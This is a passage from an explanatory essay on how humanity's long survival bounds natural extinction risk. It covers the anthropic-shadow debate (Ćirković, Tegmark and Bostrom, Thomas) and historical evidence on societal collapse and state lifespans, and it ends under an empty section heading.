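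Members of the original team have since replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's estimates were off by about two orders of magnitude. The team now also finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations. These results weaken the criticism to the extent that it relied on mushi. When the team simulated a population with a real bottleneck, FitCoal recovered it and mushi didn't. But the critics' main complaint was that FitCoal also finds bottlenecks where there are none, which can't be tested on a population that had one.

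Another possibility is that our ancestors did not form a single population at the time. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer that two groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of the ancestry of people today. They find that the group that contributed 80% went through a severe bottleneck soon after the split. But the other group was much larger at that point, so the human line would not have ended even if the first group had died out.

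The bounds hold whichever side is right. If our ancestors did spend 117,000 years close to extinction, with only an even chance of surviving, the risk averaged about 1 in 170,000 a year. If Toba also left humanity an even chance, one such event in 200,000 years would average about 1 in 290,000 a year. A real bottleneck would suggest that the natural risk is higher than survival alone indicates, but the risk in any one century would still be tiny.

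### Dangers outside the bound

All these figures are about extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit and left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Humanity could have lost nine people in ten to a disaster every few thousand years and still exist today, as long as the survivors recovered each time. Its long existence therefore doesn't place a comparable limit on how likely collapse is.

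Expert guesses about natural pandemics show how much the risk of mass death can exceed the risk of extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) describes an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the median estimate of the chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 was 5%. The median estimate for extinction was 0.05%. The extinction estimate fits within the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, but the bound doesn't apply to the 5% estimate because it covers only extinction.

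The bounds also apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons. The Neanderthals show why this condition matters. By 45,000 years ago, their line had lasted more than 540,000 years since splitting from ours, and the same formula would have put their yearly risk of extinction below about 1 in 240,000 at a relative likelihood of one in ten. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) finds that their breeding population then shrank rapidly and reached its minimum about 42,000 years ago, possibly around the time they disappeared. Our ancestors probably helped to drive some hominin species to extinction. If the Neanderthals were one of them, they had survived for so long with little exposure to the danger that wiped them out.

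Humanity's long existence only partly limits how high the risk could be from natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Suppose a natural disease now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. On the weakest bound, all natural dangers together used to pose a risk of at most 1 in 14,000 a year, so modern conditions must have multiplied the danger by more than 14. On the strictest bound, 1 in 870,000, they must have multiplied it by more than 870. Both figures are minimums because the bounds cover all natural dangers, including disease.

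Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to explain what caused such a large increase. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't rule out such an increase. For most of the past 200,000 years people lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that killed everyone in one valley often had no way of reaching the next. Modern travel could carry it to every continent within days. Medicine and public health reduce the danger, but we can't tell from the long record which effect is larger, because our ancestors had neither aeroplanes nor vaccines.

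In 2018, David Manheim criticised the use of the historical record to play down natural pandemics. Earlier analysts had reasoned that extreme natural pandemics must be rare because history contains hardly any, and that artificial ones therefore deserve more attention. Manheim argued that this ignores selection biases in the historical data and changes in the underlying causes of pandemics. He concluded that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the record suggests, but not that it is high.

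Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Manheim on both points, and their result is compatible with the criticism because the two concern disasters of different sizes. Manheim was writing about pandemics that kill tens to hundreds of millions of people, which today would be at most around a tenth of humanity. Only extinction would end humanity's record of survival, and a loss of that size falls far short of it.

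## Does it matter that only survivors can look back?

Every calculation so far has treated humanity's survival as ordinary evidence, like a driver's ten years without an accident. But people could only ever observe a past without human extinction, however dangerous the world has been. Some scientists and philosophers think this makes such a past worthless, or at least badly misleading, as evidence about the risk of extinction. Others think it is as good as any other evidence, and their argument is stronger.

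### Two groups of centenarians

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the example of David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. David has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he could presumably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy.

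If David had instead picked ten people at random in their youth, and all ten had lived to 100, he would have good evidence that the diet is healthy. The two groups could have identical medical histories, but only people in his original group had to reach 100 to be included.

Humanity looks like the group that David sought out. Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so survival seems to be a condition of being in the sample. This is an observation selection effect, which means that the conditions observers need in order to exist limit the evidence they can see.

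### A lucky planet

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this idea to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might destroy the Earth. One fear was vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower-energy state and a bubble of destruction would spread at the speed of light. A report for the laboratory had argued that if such disasters were possible, natural collisions between particles in space would almost certainly trigger them long before the collider did.

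Tegmark and Bostrom thought that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gave a false sense of security about the danger of natural collisions. Even if disasters typically sterilised each region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still be in a region that had been lucky so far.

They therefore looked for evidence that people could have observed whether or not a catastrophe had happened. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of exotic matter in the past 4.6 billion years, and people could still have evolved and noticed if, say, Neptune had. This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from it.

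Tegmark and Bostrom estimated a limit on the rate of vacuum decay from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, it would usually destroy a region before a planet could form there so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they calculated with 95% confidence that decay strikes a given place less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. At 99.9% confidence, the limit was once every 1.1 billion years.

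The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that an asteroid can only sterilise a planet that already exists. A planet that formed late is as likely to last another billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer how often asteroids strike from when a planet formed. Kent is right about asteroids and most of the other dangers on the list. Vacuum decay is an exception because it would destroy existing planets and prevent new ones from forming, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date mainly for that case.

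The limit doesn't apply to dangers that depend on technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes, or to natural disasters that would not permanently sterilise a planet.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that people have some chance of surviving. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no one could ever discover because they would have left no observers. People also use the term for the bias that these missing catastrophes are said to cause. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for human existence and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

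Their main example is a giant volcanic eruption like Toba. They set the chance that one happens in a given million years (P) at 0.5 and the chance that humanity survives it (Q) at 0.1. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had used the same figures in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. After a million years, 500 have had no eruption and all of those still have people. The other 500 have had one, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the chance that survivors find an eruption is

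PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The eruption struck half of all planets, but only one in 11 of the planets where anyone survived to study the rocks. One half is 5.5 times one eleventh, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate.

The gap widens as eruptions get deadlier. If 1 in 100 planets survived an eruption rather than 1 in 10, the factor would be 50.5. If none did, survivors would never find an eruption in their planet's past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues inferred that the past record is no guide to how likely an event is if that event is sure to wipe out humanity.

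Ćirković and colleagues used this to criticise a well-known argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees thought colliders were safe because cosmic rays have bombarded the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any collider can produce. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the survival of the Earth and the Moon is no evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to discuss it if vacuum decay had happened.

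"Anthropic Shadow" argues that survivorship biases our estimate of a natural danger only when the disaster could have killed us or our ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and estimates of that frequency come mainly from evidence on Earth. Nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it, but astronomers can search for such asteroids directly. They can also count exploding stars in other galaxies, which are too far away to threaten us.

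The arithmetic behind the 5.5 is correct. Survivors who are told that eruptions have an even chance of happening in each period should expect to find them in fewer than half of the periods in their own past. But survivors normally know how many eruptions there have been and want to estimate the chance of another, and the calculation doesn't show that they should multiply that estimate by 5.5.

### Observers who arrive early

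Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds on natural extinction risk against this kind of bias. If a species needs a long time to develop the ability to date fossils and study its own past, any species that can do so will find that it has a long past. Our 200,000 years of survival might then be much weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than they seem.

The size of the reduction depends on how observers arise. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared four possibilities. In all four, natural extinction and the development of observers are independent.

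| How observers arise | What it might represent | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| One chance event, equally likely at any time | A mutation that makes complex language possible | Less than a factor of 2 |
| One chance event that becomes likelier over time | Growing populations that speed up cultural change | Modest, unless the chance rises very steeply |
| Several chance events in sequence | Step-by-step development of tools, language and culture | Modest, unless there are many steps |
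| A fixed delay | A steady accumulation of traits with no luck involved | Can remove nearly all the evidence |

In the simplest model, the effect is small even if observers were extremely unlikely to appear. If the chance event needed for observers to appear would take more than 20 billion years on average, the strict bound on the extinction rate loosens only from 1 in 14,000 a year to 1 in 12,000. The bound at a relative likelihood of one in ten loosens from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000.

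This is surprising, because almost all species would then die out before they had any observers. But suppose that observers take a million years to appear on average, while extinction strikes after a thousand years on average. A species could still have observers if it avoided extinction for an extraordinarily long time or produced observers extraordinarily early, and the second is far more likely. The few species that had observers would typically start to study their past after about a thousand years, so they would find a record only about that long. A species that looks back on 200,000 years therefore still has strong evidence that its extinction rate was low.

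A fixed delay removes this evidence because nobody can be early. If observers always take exactly τ years to appear, every species with observers has survived at least τ years, whatever its extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then count only the time since, and the likelihood of an extinction rate μ after t years becomes

e^(−μ(t − τ)).

If the delay were 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 of humanity's 200,000 years would count as evidence, and each bound would be 20 times weaker. The strictest bound would go from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300, and the most cautious from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 700.

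For this to happen, the delay must be at least nearly fixed. To make a 200,000-year past typical for a species with an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to assume either that observers appear only after a sequence of about 16 unlikely steps, or that their chance of appearing rises extremely steeply over time. In both cases, observers had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the first 10,000 years.

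They found such confidence unreasonable. If extinction struck every 10,000 years on average, a species would have only about a 1-in-500-million chance of lasting 200,000 years (they put it at 1 in 200 million). Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky should hesitate to rule out that scientists could have appeared early by similar luck.

They also cite archaeological evidence that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups changed more than 100,000 years before others, the timing can't have been fixed. This evidence is rather indirect, because none of those groups could date fossils, but it makes a fixed delay of nearly 200,000 years hard to believe.

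### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas goes further and argues that the bounds need no correction even if the delay was fixed. He starts with an ordinary coin and changes one feature of the example at a time until it becomes a planet with deadly volcanoes.

Suppose Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. No one disputes that if it lands heads on one toss in 11, he should become confident that the chance of heads is about 1 in 11.

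Suppose Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who has a 90% chance of barking each time the coin lands heads, and she stays silent throughout. Because Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias. Whatever the bias, the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were (10% for one, 1% for two, and so on). If he had not been watching the coin, her silence would have suggested that there were few heads. As it is, he should still think that the chance of heads is about 1 in 11.

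In the next version of the example, each toss is a generation on Earth, each head is an eruption, and each bark is an eruption that kills everyone. Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where eruptions can't harm her. She finds that one generation in 11 had an eruption and that none of the eruptions killed everyone. Thomas thinks she should reason exactly as Jacob did, because the frequency of eruptions is related to whether any killed everyone in the same way that the heads are related to the barks.

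Finally, there is Jack, who lives on Earth at the same time as Jill. They can share everything they know about geology and history, including the fact that they both exist. The only remaining difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Whatever the chance of an eruption, someone with only their shared knowledge could be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why more frequent eruptions would make either likelier. So Jack should agree with Jill's estimate and has no grounds for multiplying it by 5.5.

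The natural objection is that Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past, but Jack could not. Thomas replies that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could have had different evidence.

He illustrates this with a fishing trip. Sarah uses a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about smaller ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is excellent evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but that does not stop her from learning about them in the second.

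Jack's position is like the second fishing trip. Given that there are people in his generation, no earlier eruption can have been fatal. But his generation's existence is itself evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

### What the correction leaves out

Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They know that an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, and multiplying it by 5.5 would raise the estimate to 1 in 2. To compare the two estimates, imagine a million planets where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 and another million where it is 1 in 11.

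| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 1,393 | about 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 537 | about 38,600 |
| Share of inhabited planets with exactly one past eruption | 39% | 10% |

Among inhabited planets, a single eruption is about four times as common where the chance is 1/2. This comparison makes the 5.5 seem right. Someone who takes survival for granted and asks only what survivors tend to find will conclude that eruptions are much more frequent than they appear.

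But survival is also evidence, and planets where the chance is 1/11 are about 281 times as likely to be inhabited after 11 periods. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Jacob would get the same ratio from 11 tosses of his coin with one head. The deadliness of the eruptions cancels out of the calculation, just as Gemma did.

Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes it when she interprets a negative test without considering how common the disease is among her patients. Ćirković and colleagues' correction similarly starts with planets that have already survived and leaves out how few dangerous planets survive.

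The same reply covers disasters that nobody could survive. Survivors will find that none has happened, and Thomas thinks they should conclude that the chance is close to zero. He accepts that an estimate of exactly zero will probably be too low, since a chance can't be lower than zero. But the same is true if we estimate a coin's chance of landing heads after 1,000 tails in a row. It is hard to learn much from any record with no events, so 81 years without such a disaster are weak evidence, but they are no weaker because the disaster would have killed the people counting.

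Thomas traces the bias in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' models to a similar omission. Let T be how long humanity lasts, S the time it takes to produce observers, and t the time that has passed so far. Their adjusted likelihood is

P(T ≥ t, given that T ≥ S and the extinction rate is μ).

It takes for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers, and then asks how likely it was to last until now. Thomas objects that producing observers was itself an achievement that a high extinction rate would have made unlikely. Moreover, we know that observers have appeared already, which is more than the formula assumes. Using everything we know gives

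P(T ≥ t ≥ S, given μ) = P(S ≤ t, given T ≥ t) × e^(−μt).

The first factor on the right is the chance that a species that lasts t years has produced observers by then. It doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out when we compare one rate with another. That leaves e^(−μt), the formula Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used before making any adjustment.

The difference is greatest when observers take a fixed 200,000 years to appear and have only just done so. The adjusted likelihood is then 1 for every extinction rate, so humanity's long past would be no evidence about the rate. But at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, only about one species in a million would survive long enough to have observers. In Thomas's version, that low chance is evidence against the high rate, and the original bounds stand.

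His approach even makes vacuum decay look less likely than Tegmark and Bostrom thought. Our part of space has escaped it for the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Treating that as ordinary evidence gives a 95% upper limit of about once every 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom discarded this good evidence in trying to avoid a bias, and instead got a limit of once every 2.5 billion years from the Earth's formation date.

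### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie illustrated the same dispute with a story in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could dismiss this by saying that if they had not all missed, he wouldn't be around to think about it. Leslie thought this was no answer, and that the prisoner should suspect the marksmen meant to miss.

Suppose a marksman who is trying to hit the prisoner misses one time in ten. The chance that all 50 miss by accident is then 1 in 10⁵⁰. Even if the prisoner had thought beforehand that there was only a one-in-a-billion chance of a plot to spare him, he should now be practically certain of it. A journalist watching from the wall would draw the same conclusion. The two are in the positions of Jack and Jill, and it would be odd for them to disagree.

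Suppose the prisoner must face a second volley and may choose between the same squad and a new one. If his survival had taught him nothing, he would have no preference, but hardly anyone in his place would choose the new one.

Jill was born after the eruptions she studies, yet she can still learn from them. This helps answer the objection that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have wondered how they would turn out, whereas nobody alive today was around to wonder whether humanity would survive the ice ages. The objection barely applies to nuclear war, because plenty of people now alive can remember the early Cold War, and their situation is very close to the prisoner's.

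The difficulty is more serious if there are a vast number of firing squads. With enough of them, some prisoner is bound to survive by luck, so news that someone somewhere had survived would be no evidence of a plot. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning: How Many Worlds Have Been Destroyed?* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It argues that if there are many alternate versions of Earth, a significant percentage of them have had a global nuclear catastrophe, and the fact that we avoided one is no longer a good reason to think that nuclear peace is stable.

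Whether that follows depends on how we describe the evidence. "Some Earth escaped" would be unsurprising in a large enough collection of Earths, however dangerous nuclear weapons are, whereas "this Earth escaped" is much more likely if they are not very dangerous. Philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing between these descriptions, and their two best-known proposals tend to favour different answers.

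### Self-sampling and self-indication

According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from a reference class, which is either all the observers who actually exist or some suitable group of them. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine a woman called Alice who has spent her whole life in a cell. She knows from books that Wales and the United States exist, but not how many people live there. Suppose she starts by treating every division of the population between the two as equally likely. If she then learns that she was born in Wales, she should raise the probability that Wales is the more populous country from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales actually has fewer people, but she would have reasoned well from the little she knew.

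The self-indication assumption holds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, because that person would have had more chances to exist. Critics object that it makes people absurdly confident that the universe is crowded. Brewer and colleagues calculate that under a closely related rule, Alice, in her cell, could conclude from her existence alone that there is a 99.9% chance that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

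To see what these assumptions imply for the shadow, we can return to the million planets and suppose that the chance of an eruption is either 1/2 on every planet or 1/11 on every planet. Each inhabited planet has the same number of people in every period. You live in the eleventh period, on a planet with one past eruption.

| Assumption | Reference class | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
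| Self-indication | Makes no difference here | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | Everyone alive in any of the 11 periods | 1/11, by 13 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | Everyone who ever lives | 1/11, by 8 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | Only people alive in the eleventh period | 1/2, by 4 to 1 |

Under self-indication, you compare the number of people in your position under each hypothesis, so you get the same answer as with Jacob's coin. Under self-sampling, you compare the *share* of the reference class that is in your position. Many more people live in total if the chance is the lower one, 1/11, so each position is a smaller share of the whole and the evidence for the lower chance is weaker. The same effect underlies the "doomsday argument" that humanity probably won't last very long, because otherwise people alive today would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Here it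 reduces the odds from 72:1 to 13:1 or 8:1, which still favour the lower chance.

The shadow appears only in the bottom row, where the reference class contains only those who have survived as long as you have. Ćirković and colleagues don't argue for such a class, and there are good reasons to avoid it. It is hard to say what would count as the same stage of history on another planet. Using this class would also lead Leslie's prisoner to the wrong conclusion. If he compares himself only with other prisoners who have survived a firing squad, he can never learn anything from having survived.

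Thomas would rather not depend on either assumption. He thinks that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, as Jacob does with his coin, and not worry about what someone with no idea who they are ought to think. He expects this to be controversial, and it is probably the weakest point in his argument. On the self-sampling assumption, Jacob and Jill are in slightly different positions, because eruptions affect how many people ever live and coin tosses don't. But the effect of this difference, shown in the middle rows of the table, applies to Jill on Mars as much as to Jack on Earth, so it gives Jack no special reason to distrust his planet's past.

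The wider debate is far from settled. Brewer and colleagues propose a third rule, full indexical conditioning, which multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person out of all observers, given that they exist. It aims to use everything you know about yourself without favouring theories on which the universe has more observers. They argue that the choice of reference class, which has troubled the self-sampling assumption for decades, doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, though a class that is too small gives wrong answers.

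Brewer and colleagues do not discuss the anthropic shadow or Thomas's paper. Their rule favours 1/11 by 8 to 1 when applied to the million planets with everyone who ever lives as the reference class. The reference class that produces the shadow seems too small by their standard, because the question is how often planets die and that class leaves out everyone on the planets that died.

Their rule does preserve part of Tegmark and Bostrom's point. In a universe with very many habitable planets, the fact that somebody exists somewhere is almost no evidence about how dangerous planets are. The useful evidence is what people know about their own situation, such as how long life has survived on their planet.

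Another critic, Burock (2025), argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the same reasoning applies to observers as to any other set of things when we are unsure how one of them was selected. If so, survival should work like Gemma's silence, and we need no separate theory of what it means to be the one looking back.

### Collapse leaves witnesses

Even if the anthropic shadow were real, it would have little effect on estimates of how likely civilisation is to collapse. By definition, some people survive a collapse, and they would know about it or could find the ruins.

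Under Ćirković and colleagues' own formula, the effect quickly disappears as a catastrophe becomes less likely to kill everyone. Suppose there was an even chance of a nuclear war by now, and that one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, a figure Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for illustration. Out of 2,000 worlds, 1,000 would have had no nuclear war, 999 would have had one that left survivors, and one would be empty. Almost exactly half of the inhabited worlds would have a nuclear war in their past, so the correction factor would be 1.0005, compared with 5.5 for the volcanoes.

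If we counted people instead of worlds, a collapse that killed 99% of people would make such collapses look somewhat rarer than they are, because few people would be left to look back on it. But this version of the argument has the same flaw as the original. It starts from the people who are left and leaves out that living in an unharmed world is itself evidence that such collapses are uncommon. The effect would also shrink as the population recovered.

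So survivorship bias does not explain why we see no global collapse in the past, though our history is still a sample of one.

Older and smaller societies provide many more cases, but these are prone to ordinary survivorship bias. Archaeologists can't easily study a people who built in wood, wrote nothing down and scattered after a few bad harvests. They know far more about societies that lasted long enough to leave stone walls and archives. Counts of how often past societies survived their crises will therefore tend to include too many of the sturdy ones.

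## Did past societies survive their crises, and did survival make them sturdier?

Humanity has survived every crisis so far, and the argument from past survival starts from this fact. But many societies did not survive. Some lost most of their people, and others mainly lost their governments and trade. Medieval Europe, by contrast, kept functioning through a plague that killed up to half its population.

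### Four collapses and a plague

In the thirteenth century BC, several rich states traded with one another around the eastern Mediterranean. They included Egypt, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey, the Syrian port of Ugarit and the palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece. Within about fifty years of 1200 BC, the Hittite empire had broken up, attackers had burned Ugarit, and fire had destroyed most of the Greek palaces. Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries. Many estimates put Greece's population loss at half or more, though they are based on counts of settlements, a crude measure of population. Egypt survived but lost its empire abroad.

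The last Roman emperor in Italy lost his throne in AD 476. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height, and well under 100,000 by the mid-sixth century. The west also lost its tax-funded army and much of its long-distance trade in everyday goods. The eastern half of the empire carried on from Constantinople for almost another thousand years.

The cities of the southern Maya lowlands, in and around northern Guatemala, held several million people in the eighth century. Between about 760 and 910, the kings of one city after another stopped putting up dated monuments. Most of the cities then emptied, and some archaeologists think the region lost as much as 90% of its population. Maya cities further north in Yucatán did well for part of the same period, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

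The largest loss followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas in 1492. In 2019 the geographer Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that the population there was about 60 million at the time and had fallen by around 90% by 1600. Most died of diseases new to the continent, and war, forced labour and famine killed many more. The dead made up about a tenth of humanity. Spanish forces and their local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521 and the Inca capital in 1533. Even this was a regional collapse as defined here, because states and trade continued in Europe, Asia and Africa.

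Some of these cases only loosely fit the requirement that a collapse be rapid. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, note that the countryside of the western empire had been losing people long before imperial power failed, and that depopulation in the Americas took centuries. People in the early decades of such a decline might reasonably have thought their society was surviving its crises.

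The Black Death is the optimists' best example. *Humanity's Endgame*, by the journalist Wismayer, puts the death toll at as much as half of Europe's population in the middle of the fourteenth century. Yet most institutions, including kingdoms, courts, towns and the Church, continued to function. Charles IV founded a university in Prague in 1348, as the plague spread. England's Parliament passed a law to hold down wages in 1351, and by 1355 England and France were back at war. The plague killed a larger share of the people in its path than almost any war, and Europe's population took more than a century to recover, but it was not a collapse in the sense used here because these institutions survived.

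The death toll alone doesn't determine whether a society collapses. European societies absorbed enormous losses in the Black Death, but the epidemics in the Americas show that societies can't always do so. One difference is that the peoples of the Americas faced new diseases and invaders together, whereas no conquering army arrived in Europe with the plague.

### Collapse or transformation?

Many historians and archaeologists dislike the word "collapse". In *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), the historian Peter Brown described the end of the western empire as part of a long transformation, in which much of the religion, law and learning of the Roman world survived in new forms. The archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins objected in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that this plays down a steep fall in living standards. Good pottery, tiled roofs and low-value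 coins, once common even in modest Roman households, became rare across much of the west, and farm animals got smaller.

By contrast, Luke Kemp, a researcher on global risk at Cambridge, uses evidence from human bones in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) to argue that collapse often helped ordinary people. Wismayer reports Kemp's finding that by the end of the western Roman empire its people were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends predicted, and that people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after it fell. Kemp also distrusts the laments that survive from such periods, because most of their writers had something to lose. Much of an Egyptian text about the end of the Old Kingdom, for instance, complains that the poor are getting rich.

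This is a useful corrective, but skeletons from after a collapse are those of survivors or their descendants. If half the population is gone, those who remain have more land each and may well eat better, as Europeans did after the Black Death. Kemp's modern example has a similar weakness. He says that in the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by 20%. But a famine early in that decade killed about 200,000 people, and Somalis also received food aid and money from relatives abroad, help that was not available to the Maya.

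Both sides can be right about Rome, because one is describing beliefs and customs and the other is describing material goods such as roofs and pots. Word choice matters more in the argument from survival. If a society survives whenever its language or religion does, almost every society has survived, but that would do little to reassure someone who wants to know whether there will be food and a government in thirty years. An event can also be a collapse even if it benefits most of the people who survive it.

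### How long states last

A handful of famous cases can't provide a base rate, so several researchers have turned to lists of states with start and end dates. States are easier to date than civilisations, but the endings counted can differ widely. In Kemp's (2024) *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an end may be a complete breakdown, a change of constitution like Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the throne. The list leaves out the Maya and 29 other peoples and polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain.

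| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman (2011) | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | Compared lifespans with a constant-risk curve | Good match, average about 220 years |
| Ciliberti (2025) | 168 empires over five millennia | The same, with a formal test of fit | Good match, average 298 years |
| Scheffer and colleagues (2023) | 324 states in one database and 291 in another | Compared several curves for how risk changes with age | Risk rises for about two centuries, then levels off |
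| Wand (2024) | The same two databases | Assumed constant risk and missing short-lived states | Fits almost as well as rising risk |

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, found that the lifespans of the empires he studied fit well with the constant-risk curve that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for species. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same with four times as many empires. The average lifespan in Arbesman's data corresponds to a risk of roughly 0.45% a year, or a 20% chance that an empire of any age ends within the next 50 years. The average in Ciliberti's data corresponds to roughly 0.34% a year, or a 15% chance over the same period.

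Ciliberti's test gave a p-value of 0.71, so the lifespans don't differ significantly from the curve. As he notes, this doesn't prove that the risk is constant. The test is also more lenient than it looks, because he set the curve's average to match that of the data he was testing.

Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, and colleagues including Kemp reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates how the risk of death changes with age. If states faced a constant risk, the shortest lifespans would be the most common. Fewer states ended early than this would predict, and the most common lifespan was about 200 years. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their conclusion that new states enjoy "some benefit of youth", which fades over the first two centuries.

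This ageing is much milder than human ageing. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, which is why hardly anyone lives far past 100. A state's risk stops rising, so a few states last for many centuries. Kemp and his co-authors report in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025), a reprinted BBC article, that the pattern remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. The team also allowed for disputed dates. For example, the eastern Roman empire can be said to have ended in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or in 1453, when the city fell to the Ottomans.

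But short-lived states could simply be missing from the records. Wand (2024) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may have classed it as a revolt. One of the two databases mostly sampled the past once a century, so it would omit a state that rose and fell between two samples unless somebody had deliberately added it.

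Suppose states face a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year, and a state's chance of getting into the database is 18% if it lasted 20 years, 63% if it lasted 100 and 95% if it lasted 300. The most common *recorded* lifespan would then be about 110 years, even though no state became frailer with age. Wand fitted a model of this kind to both databases. It matched the data on the 324 states essentially as well as Scheffer's model did, and the other database only slightly worse. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing result, but that result now depends on how many short-lived states historians have missed, which is very hard to find out.

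The studies disagree about whether old states are more at risk than young ones, but none found that old states are safer. This counts against the idea that surviving crises makes a society sturdier. Even without that effect, if some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones should fall first and the average risk among the rest should drop, as it did among the 1,000 imaginary worlds in the discussion of the Lindy effect. If risk stays level instead, individual states may be weakening as they age, cancelling out the effect of losing the weakest. Alternatively, the databases may be missing many early failures. In that case, the true risk among young states is higher than the databases imply, and older states may be safer by comparison after all.

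Empires also do not reliably show signs of decline before they collapse. Ciliberti measured their size over time by counting how many modern countries each one covered. Those that lasted longer than three centuries typically shrank before the end, while those that fell sooner stayed at their full size until they collapsed. A contemporary map of these shorter-lived empires would have shown no sign of trouble.

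### Do repeated shocks build resilience?

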